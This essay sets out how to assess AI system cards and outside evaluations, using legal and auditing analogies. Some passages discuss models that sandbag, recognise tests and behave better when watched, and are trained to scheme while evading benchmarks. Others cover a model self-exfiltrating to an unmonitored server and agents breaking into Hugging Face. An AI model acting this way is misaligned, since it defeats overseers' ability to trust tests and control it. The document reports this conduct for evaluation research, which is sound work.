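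Under the ruling, an agency may draw up a proposal, and even name the option it prefers, before it studies the effects, but it may not commit itself until the study is done. The judges ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and write a new assessment. They worried that officials who had already committed themselves would repeat their conclusion, so they put the burden on the government to show, if the case returned, that it had done the new work objectively. The new assessment also found no significant impact, and in December 2002 another panel of the same court rejected it as inadequate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (2002), the panel found that the assessment had not properly examined the effect on local whales or the precedent that the hunt might set.

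Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented from the 2000 ruling, though he called the question of timing close. In his view, NOAA was not yet committed because it still had to approve regulations before whaling could begin. He compared the majority's rule to booking the hall and paying the band before the couple is engaged, since the whaling commission might well have refused the quota and made the study pointless. He also objected that the majority had found nothing wrong with the text of the assessment. Of course the agency wanted a particular answer, he wrote, and judges who punish written signs of that will only drive them off the record into "the land of winks and nods".

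That warning also applies to AI launches. If outsiders treat every early launch date as proof of bad faith, companies will learn to keep such dates out of their documents. His other suggestion, to judge a study by its contents, works less well for a system card, because the most important flaw may be that the developer never ran certain tests.

GPT-4o would be a mixed case under the majority's reasoning. OpenAI's leaders had set the date before the final tests, much as NOAA had signed its contract before its assessment. But if the fallback was real, it served the same purpose as the condition NOAA left out, because OpenAI could have acted on a bad result and still launched in May.

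### What remains of the rule

Until 2025, a federal regulation, *40 CFR 1502.2* (2020), required agencies to use impact statements to assess proposed actions "rather than justifying decisions already made". It also barred them from committing resources before the final decision in ways that would prejudice the choice between alternatives.

That text is no longer in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, had issued binding rules on environmental reviews. The council concluded that without the order it might lack the authority to bind other agencies. It withdrew all of the rules, effective 11 April 2025, and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) records about 108,000 public comments, most of them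 form letters, none of which changed the council's conclusion about its authority.

The Act still requires an impact statement to list any irreversible commitments of federal resources that a project would involve. But a duty to list commitments is weaker than a duty to finish the study before making them. In *Metcalf*, the Ninth Circuit based its timing rule largely on regulations that the council has now withdrawn and on earlier cases that interpreted them, so the precedent has lost part of its legal basis. Agencies now write their own procedures. In the council's guidance to them, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, Scarlett (2025) recommends putting efficiency and certainty above any other policy objective. She also suggests that agencies consider voluntarily relying on the old rules when they finish or defend reviews begun under them.

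The Supreme Court has also made such studies harder to challenge. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025, it told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail. As Scarlett quotes the ruling, the ultimate question is whether the agency's final decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, and the study is only one part of that. This seems closer to Kleinfeld's approach than to the majority's. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out that a court may also leave a decision in force while the agency corrects a faulty study.

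The Ninth Circuit has since applied the same deference to environmental assessments, the kind of study at issue in *Metcalf*, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 13 cases published after the Supreme Court's ruling and put the agencies' success rate at 92%. Thirteen cases are too few to show how much of that rate is due to the ruling, and the figure does not separate disputes about timing from other disputes.

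The Supreme Court is now considering when an agency has made a decision. In May 2021, without first studying the environmental effects, the US Air Force applied to renew a permit to blow up old munitions on a beach in Guam. A local group sued before Guam's environmental regulator had ruled on the application. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court To Decide Case That Could Redefine Boundaries*, the government argues that an application starts a process and settles nothing until the regulator acts. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in February 2025, holding that the Air Force had committed itself to a place and a method by applying. A dissenting judge, quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Poised To Revisit NEPA And RCRA*, warned that this reasoning could "envelop almost any decision made by an agency".

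The justices heard the case on 7 October 2026. *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that they seemed reluctant to rule that the group could not sue yet. The group's lawyer, David Henkin, said it was impossible to predict the outcome from the justices' questions (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, *Guam’s battle over beach detonations goes to the Supreme Court*, 2026). A ruling should come by the summer of 2027. The justices may decide only when courts can review a decision, without settling whether a late study is valid.

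An AI company could make the same argument as the Air Force if its board had yet to approve a launch date. How much the board's approval means depends partly on how often the board refuses. Guam's regulator had granted the Air Force's permits for nearly four decades before it delayed this one.

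## Checking what was tested against what was claimed

A test can finish in good time and still be too narrow to support the company's claims about it. In the hypothetical launch of 14 May, the testers found only that they could not get the model to help an amateur make a biological weapon. They did not learn what an expert could do with it, whether it could break into computers, or how it behaved after any later changes.

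A reader can check a real launch by writing down the company's public claim and the broadest statement that the tests support, then comparing the two. Any gap usually comes from choices about scope, and the system card contains some evidence of most of these choices.

### Six choices of scope

Developers choose which version of a model to test, and can get a pass from a checkpoint that is weaker than the product or behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared four training stages of an open model, Olmo3-32B, and counted how often its answers showed any sign of recognizing that it was being tested. The rate rose from 0.9% at the first stage to 6.1% at the last. In a system card, a phrase such as "early checkpoint", or a result with no version attached, may indicate that the tested version was not the product. For Claude Opus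 4.6, Anthropic checked whether the model had deliberately done badly on tests of dangerous abilities. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final one, and a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. It found no explicit cases. Mixing versions is a sensible way to search for a problem, but a reader needs to know how many transcripts came from the final snapshot before applying the finding to the product.

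Developers also choose whether to test with safeguards on or off, and the right choice depends on the claim. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers have to switch its safeguards off, because a refusal can look like inability. If the claim is that the product will not help a criminal, they have to leave the safeguards on and try to bypass them. Some scores don't distinguish refusal from inability. AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks models to carry out harmful tasks, measures how much of each task the model completes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, turned this into a safety score that does not count refusals separately, so a model that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Of the 18 models they compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score and was among the weakest at science questions. Developers should state in the card whether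 the safeguards were on and how the testers scored refusals.

Customers connect models to browsers, databases and other software, so a test without these tools may describe a weaker system than the one on sale. A careful card therefore lists the tools the model had in the test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It found that 34 ran in a sandbox (a closed environment) and 26 restricted the tools. A sandbox is often a sensible precaution, but a company that tests in one should not claim to know how the agent behaves on the open internet.

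Weak elicitation can produce a pass even when the version, safeguards and tools are right. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in a hacking benchmark. When researchers on another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. If a card omits the number of attempts, the supporting software, and whether testers retrained the model to bring out the ability, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects limited ability or weak elicitation.

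The most extreme way to narrow an evaluation is to leave out a harm entirely. If testers examine biology and hacking but not fraud, the model cannot fail on fraud. An omitted harm doesn't appear on the model card, so readers need their own list of harms to compare it with. They can start with the harms in the developer's own framework, then add those raised by the uses it advertises. A model sold as a companion needs tests of how long conversations affect lonely people, even if it has been tested on biology.

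Finally, a company can test a model only for its public launch, even though its staff may already have used it for months. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training and using a powerful model inside the company could be catastrophic if the model pursued its own goals, for example by copying itself to an unmonitored server. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. A card that gives test dates but not the date of first internal use leaves out the period when staff used the model before launch.

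### Safety scores that rise with ability

Some safety tests favour a launch because their scores rise with a model's general ability. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues with the same title as Scholl's post, examined how many safety benchmarks have this problem.

Ren and colleagues first built a capability score. They collected results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, for 26 chat models. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, so that none counted for more just because its scores varied more. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled results and PC₁ is the list of weights, then:

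capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. In the printed part of the ranking, scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for a small Qwen model.

They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared that ranking with the capability ranking using Spearman's correlation. This is 100% if the two orders are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates as strongly with capability is hard to tell apart from another ability test. They called correlations below 40% low.

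| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as accuracy warrants | 20.1% |
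| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack text | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. In several areas, the result depended on the benchmark. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms but also more inclined to flatter users. The formula could also change the result. On the same questions, one measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error in the table. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model gets more answers right.

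A safety benchmark result can be accurate even when it correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, and users benefit whatever the cause. But it is misleading to credit the gain to safety work, or to conclude that the model is safer overall when the same growth in ability has made it more useful to someone building a weapon. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. They also accuse Google DeepMind of reporting one part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety measure, although that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability and BBQ's designers meant it only as a comparison.

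These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and may not hold for the models of late 2026. The sample was also small. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores across seven models, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The gap between TruthfulQA and GCG is probably too large to be due to chance, but Discrim-Eval might well have fallen on the other side of the 40% line with different models.

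*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) built on the study by measuring how nine of the benchmarks that did not track capability correlate with one another. Many had very low correlations, except for three that measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A good result on bias is therefore weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, and a developer that reports only its best area leaves its model's safety in the others unknown.

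Wang and colleagues found the same disagreement among benchmarks for agents. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, a test in which models read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they were safe. It recognised only 4% of them. R-Judge's headline score has a separate fault. It combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, is right 52.7% of the time, and scores 0.690. That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once and call their analysis exploratory, but the 0.690 score follows arithmetically from the share of unsafe records.

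*Safety Washing*, the 2026 ICML paper, tries to turn such criticisms into an audit. It describes five mechanisms by which tests overestimate a model's safety and combines them into a "Safety Washing Index", an auditors' checklist with four formal requirements. It also tries to separate a structural gap between scores and behaviour from the ordinary problem that users and testers ask models different things. The paper supports the five mechanisms with published results. These can show that each mechanism occurs, but not how common it is or whether models with a bad index score do more harm in use. An auditor could use the index as a list of questions, but its score needs testing against real incidents before anyone relies on it to approve or block a launch.

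### What it means to find nothing

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a dangerous task for testers may still be able to do it. There is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do. A model that has only some of the skills for a task may also pick up the rest from material a user gives it. Barnett and Thiergart regard this as a basic limit of judging ability from behaviour, which more thorough testing cannot remove.

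The limit is less serious when the concern is people misusing a model, because testers then need to find only what an attacker could find. A developer can also give testers advantages that an attacker lacks, such as a version without safety training and permission to retrain it. Testers lose those advantages if the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are published or stolen, because attackers can then retrain it too. Even with those advantages, testers may find less than a government could. When the concern is a model acting on its own, testers have to find everything the model could do, including things no human has thought of.

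A clean result is still evidence, but its value depends on how often the test would have caught a real danger. In the earlier example, a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and passing the full test, which catches 80% of dangerous models, lowered that chance to 2.3%. If poor elicitation meant that the test caught only 5%, then out of 1,000 models it would pass 95 dangerous ones and 855 safe ones, and the chance of danger after a pass would still be 10%. System cards seldom give readers a way to work out how often a test would catch a dangerous model.

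One way to check what safety tests can detect is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the tests find it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes training three open models to scheme in a harmless way and then running 13 standard safety benchmarks on them. Three of the four most routine benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, showed no change in any of the models. The fourth, which measures compliance with harmful requests, detected the fault in a version saved before the last round of training. Benchmarks aimed at the planted traits, such as self-preservation, did better, but their success varied by model. This was a deliberately hard case, because the researchers wanted to show that such a model could escape notice. A developer could still run the same exercise on its own tests before relying on them.

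In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that a company relying on a clean result makes at least three assumptions: that it has thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that no model could do the dangerous task without also succeeding at the test task, and that its testers brought out the model's full ability. They want regulators to make companies publish and defend these assumptions, and outside experts to review the defence. Under such a rule, the company in the hypothetical launch would have had to defend its decision to consider only amateurs, its choice of tasks and its nine days of elicitation.

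They list seven more assumptions that companies rely on when they use tests to argue that the next, larger model will also be safe. Such companies expect milder abilities to appear before the dangerous ones, as a warning. But both might appear together, or the gap might be too short for the next round of tests to fall within it.

The more demanding part of the proposal is that a company should stop development if it cannot justify its assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart believe many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, especially for models acting on their own, so a strict regulator might have to halt some projects immediately. People who consider the danger remote will reject this requirement. They have less reason to reject disclosure, which takes little effort and would show readers where a company's argument is weakest.

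### How safe is safe enough?

Even a good measurement needs a limit to compare it with. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers use weaker and vaguer limits than older safety-critical fields, and that developers should not set them at all. The paper is mainly about military uses of AI, but much of its criticism concerns the companies' general frameworks.

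Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should stay below about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and that designers should aim for a much lower risk. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept, but at an AI company the same people often do both.

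Engineers in these fields also grade a protective system, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often it fails when needed. At the lowest "safety integrity level" it may fail up to 10% of the time, and at the highest no more than 0.01%. But OpenAI's framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Khlaaf and Myers West object to similar language elsewhere, such as claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", made without a probability or a definition of catastrophe.

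Some critics object to testing a model's safety in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles of every kind. Similarly, a traditional safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. They say AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" for much looser arguments, which may lead officials to believe that a product meets standards it has never met.

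A defender of the companies could reply that these failure rates suit machines that break down at random, whereas the main danger from a chatbot may be a person who keeps trying. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the 1% failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker. There is also no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a rate. On this view, a threshold based on what a model can do is a reasonable substitute until better evidence exists.

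The reply explains why AI companies cannot simply copy the nuclear industry's numbers, but not why they alone should decide what risk the public will bear. It also weakens the companies' own test scores, because a pass rate cannot support a claim of safety if a failure rate cannot support a safety limit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduced safety to a pass or fail rate, treating it as a probability of harm without considering how serious each failure would be.

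### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test roughly as it would in use. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual or hide an ability, and the system card would then record a pass from which readers can learn little about the product.

One common check is to search a model's answers and written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Heidari and colleagues found that this can miss a great deal. They studied six open models with a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model recognized a test. The probe's detections were also almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test.

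The probe may partly have detected differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, rather than recognition of a test. Still, when Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed the internal signal towards "test", models such as Olmo3-7B talked more about being tested, so the signal is probably related to recognition. Another limitation is that the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A developer that reports only how rarely its model mentions a test leaves open the important question of whether the model recognises tests without mentioning them.

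*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a fuller approach. The institute counts models' unprompted remarks about being tested and also asks models to tell examples of tests from examples of real use. It warns that some recognition of tests may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so a model could reasonably suspect that the situation is artificial.

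A model's recognition that it was being tested has already prevented an outside evaluator from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it in February 2026. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes Apollo's statement that it found no "egregious misalignment" in preliminary testing. Apollo declined to give an assessment, although readers would have taken that statement alone as a pass. According to Heidari and colleagues' summary of the system card, Apollo considered its results unreliable because the model had so often remarked on being tested.

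A decision rule that covers only passes and adverse results leaves executives free to treat this outcome, which is neither, as they like. Anthropic launched the model. That was not necessarily wrong, since the company had other evidence, but Apollo's work could not count in favour of the launch.

Developers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when researchers damped the relevant internal signals, the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than an unaltered Opus 4.6. If the notes are accurate, the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but recognition did not explain most of its good behaviour. Suppressing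 recognition can also have side effects. One of the models that Heidari and colleagues altered sometimes returned empty answers.

### Setting the claim beside the evidence

Zach Stein-Perlman's 2025 review, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticizes OpenAI for not explaining how it got from its biology test scores to its conclusion. The same criticism applies to any model card that gives a score and a verdict without explaining how one led to the other. Researchers have suggested several ways to fill that gap. Ren and colleagues want each new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capability. Wang and colleagues ask that a safety score come with an account of what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested.

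Anthropic provided more of this reasoning than usual in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, which argues that the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by working against people. METR's full review restates the argument claim by claim. One claim is that Anthropic's assessment "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The assessment drew on simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use and outside testing. Another claim is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment.

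The first claim depends heavily on the second. If a model could hide its goals, Anthropic would have found no evidence of them whether or not they existed. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, makes this argument about alignment assessments in general. It suggests measuring how well a model can notice that it is being tested and hide what it is doing, then using the result to decide how much to trust an assessment that finds no problems.

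METR (2026) saw an unredacted copy of the report and agreed with its overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it disagreed most about how much the alignment assessment could detect. METR thought that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate test recognition more deeply.

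METR also said it would have been less sure of its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That track record is useful evidence about the model, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to launch.

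## Finding out who commissioned, paid for and published the evaluation

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical launch of 14 May hires an outside laboratory instead of using its own safety team. The developer picks the laboratory, pays its fee, tells it to test only whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and reads the report before anyone else. Newspapers would report that independent experts had tested the model. But the laboratory wants to work for the developer again, so it has a reason to avoid results the developer would dislike.

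A reader who sees an outside evaluator's name in a system card should ask six questions about the terms of the work:

1. Who chose the evaluator? A developer with a free choice can avoid evaluators known to be strict.
2. Who paid, and could the result affect the fee or later work?
3. Who set the scope? An evaluator may have had no say over the version, the harms or the safeguards it tested.
4. Who could end the evaluator's access? A developer can punish a critic simply by not inviting it to test the next model.
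5. Who approved publication? A developer may check a report only for trade secrets, or it may be able to remove conclusions.
6. Did anyone have to disclose adverse results? If not, an evaluation that went badly may never appear in the system card.

The best evidence that the answers matter comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when someone else chooses and pays them.

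Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant hired and paid the auditor. Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

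The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
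- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, the researchers paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne dust, but 59% of the engineers' own readings were over it. The auditors had put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit was presumably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a very low one.

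The results for all pollutants together were similar:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row is calculated from the other two, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. It can be roughly compared with the case of the model that had a 10% chance of being dangerous, where a test had to catch more than 57% of dangerous models before a pass could justify a launch. A test would easily clear that threshold if it were as reliable as the new audits, but would fall well short if it were only as reliable as the old ones.

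Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system, so the researchers had not simply recruited more honest people.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, which they thought were genuine, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

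The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants that were over the limit but below 1.5 times it. More honest audits would probably not have made any plant clean up if the regulator had ignored them.

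In the first year, 30% of plants under the new system and 26% under the old one filed no audit, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Likewise, better terms for evaluators do not make a developer commission an outside evaluation.

### What the researchers could not separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately.

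The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy payments began. This suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but the researchers introduced them for every plant in the new system at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. The repeat visits may also have mattered, because after engineers unexpectedly rechecked a plant under the old system, the firm that had audited it reported more accurately at other plants under that system.

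The changes probably depended on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even if the readings are sometimes checked. A regulator who assigns auditors but lets the fee fall below the cost of the work will not get proper measurements. Duflo and colleagues also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

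An AI company that copied just one of the four changes could not expect the 80% improvement. For example, if it paid evaluators through an independent fund but still chose them itself, they would still have a reason to please the company.

### Bias without invented results

Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently made up their numbers. Critics of AI evaluators mostly worry instead that sincere people become too generous towards a company they depend on. An evaluator might accept a narrow scope, interpret a doubtful result in the company's favour, or soften a conclusion.

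Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and their co-authors argued in 1997 and 2002 that financial auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues treat their experiment as a test of whether better incentives can overcome such ties. Reporting improved a great deal, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument. But the researchers also assigned auditors at random, which would have separated many of them from familiar clients, and auditors who had stayed with those clients might have improved less.

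Credit-rating agencies provide a closer comparison, because a rating is an expert judgment about an uncertain future. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, at one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite both studies as signs of bias. But neither study randomly assigned who paid, so other differences between the teams or agencies could explain some of the results.

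### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The direction of the Gujarat result probably applies to AI evaluation, but the size of the effect does not. The old audits were so poor that they left a lot of room for improvement, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors.

Repeat checks are also harder in AI. An engineer could return to the same chimney and measure the same gas. If the developer keeps the same version of a model available, a second evaluator can rerun a test on it and check whether the first reported the scores honestly. But if both evaluators fail to bring out a dangerous ability, their results will agree and both will be wrong. It would also be hard to pay AI evaluators for accuracy, because nobody has a true reading to compare with theirs.

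Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they competed hard on price. AI has far fewer specialist evaluators, and each has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with few firms, but they add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator, even when very few firms dominate.

Random assignment would also need adapting, because an evaluator may spend weeks learning how a developer's systems work, and that effort would be wasted if every launch had a different evaluator. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing. An outside body could, for example, assign an evaluator to a developer for three years and then assign a new evaluator.

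### What evaluators receive, and from whom

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, publishes enough about itself to answer several of the six questions. It is funded mostly by donors and says it has never accepted money from AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* adds that the organisation takes no compensation for its risk assessments. A central pool like Gujarat's would change little for METR, because the developers it assesses do not pay it.

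AI companies do give METR free use of their models, in amounts METR describes as significant. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's head, Barnes, listed this among the organisation's conflicting incentives and said that several companies provided free access for research even when METR was not evaluating a particular model. At that time, METR was also open to donations from AI companies' employees, other than senior decision-makers, if these donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But early access to an unreleased model can come only from its developer, not from donors.

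METR's website lists 22 assessments, of which METR marks 19 as partnerships with a company and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR worked with the developer every time it assessed a model with unpublished weights. A developer that fell out with METR could stop it from testing such a model before launch, though the list does not show that METR softened any of the 19 assessments.

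The terms of METR's earliest work, on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, were particularly weak. METR has since said that nobody should consider this work an audit. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of it, so the testers had no right or duty to tell outsiders what they found. Nobody formally expected their findings to affect the launch. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the testers as saying they would need the final version of GPT-4, and the chance to retrain it themselves, before they could reliably assess its risky abilities.

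METR has had better terms since then. It saw an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and publicly called several of its claims weak. In August 2026, with OpenAI's cooperation, it published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, although the break-in was already public. These cases show that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on, but they don't show how often evaluators hold back criticism. After an earlier review of Anthropic, METR admitted that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

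Outsiders would find it hard to count evaluations that ended without a published report. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, who developed it and when it will be evaluated, and they discuss it by codename. A developer would be reckless to share an unreleased model without such precautions, but they can also hide evaluations that a developer or evaluator chose not to publish, so a list of published assessments may be incomplete.

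Other evaluators have different sources of money. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, so they do not need fees from developers, but they need developers' cooperation to test a closed model before launch. The British institute has described its work with Google DeepMind as part of the company's wider collaboration with the government. Apollo Research began with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had also funded OpenAI. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, is a private company, so a reader should ask whether the developer was its customer.

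Some evaluators are also connected to one another. The British institute both donates to METR and partners with it. If the two reach the same conclusion about a model, their agreement is somewhat weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected organisations.

Publication terms can matter as much as funding. OpenAI reviews evaluators' reports for confidentiality and accuracy. This can catch mistakes and protect secrets, but it also lets the company dispute the conclusions before the public sees them. An evaluator can help readers judge the report by stating whether it had the final say over the report and whether it removed anything at the developer's request.

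### Access and time

An evaluator with generous donors and full freedom to publish can still learn little if the developer shows it little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, or lets them retrain it on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and change its inner workings in full. Charnock and colleagues combine these with different amounts of information to propose three levels:

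| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A large gain in ability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a launch that depends on the results |

Evaluators often get only black-box access (AL1), but Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them the fullest access when the launch decision depends on the evaluation. If a developer says an outside test was decisive but gave the evaluator only AL1 access, a reader should ask why the developer trusted such limited evidence.

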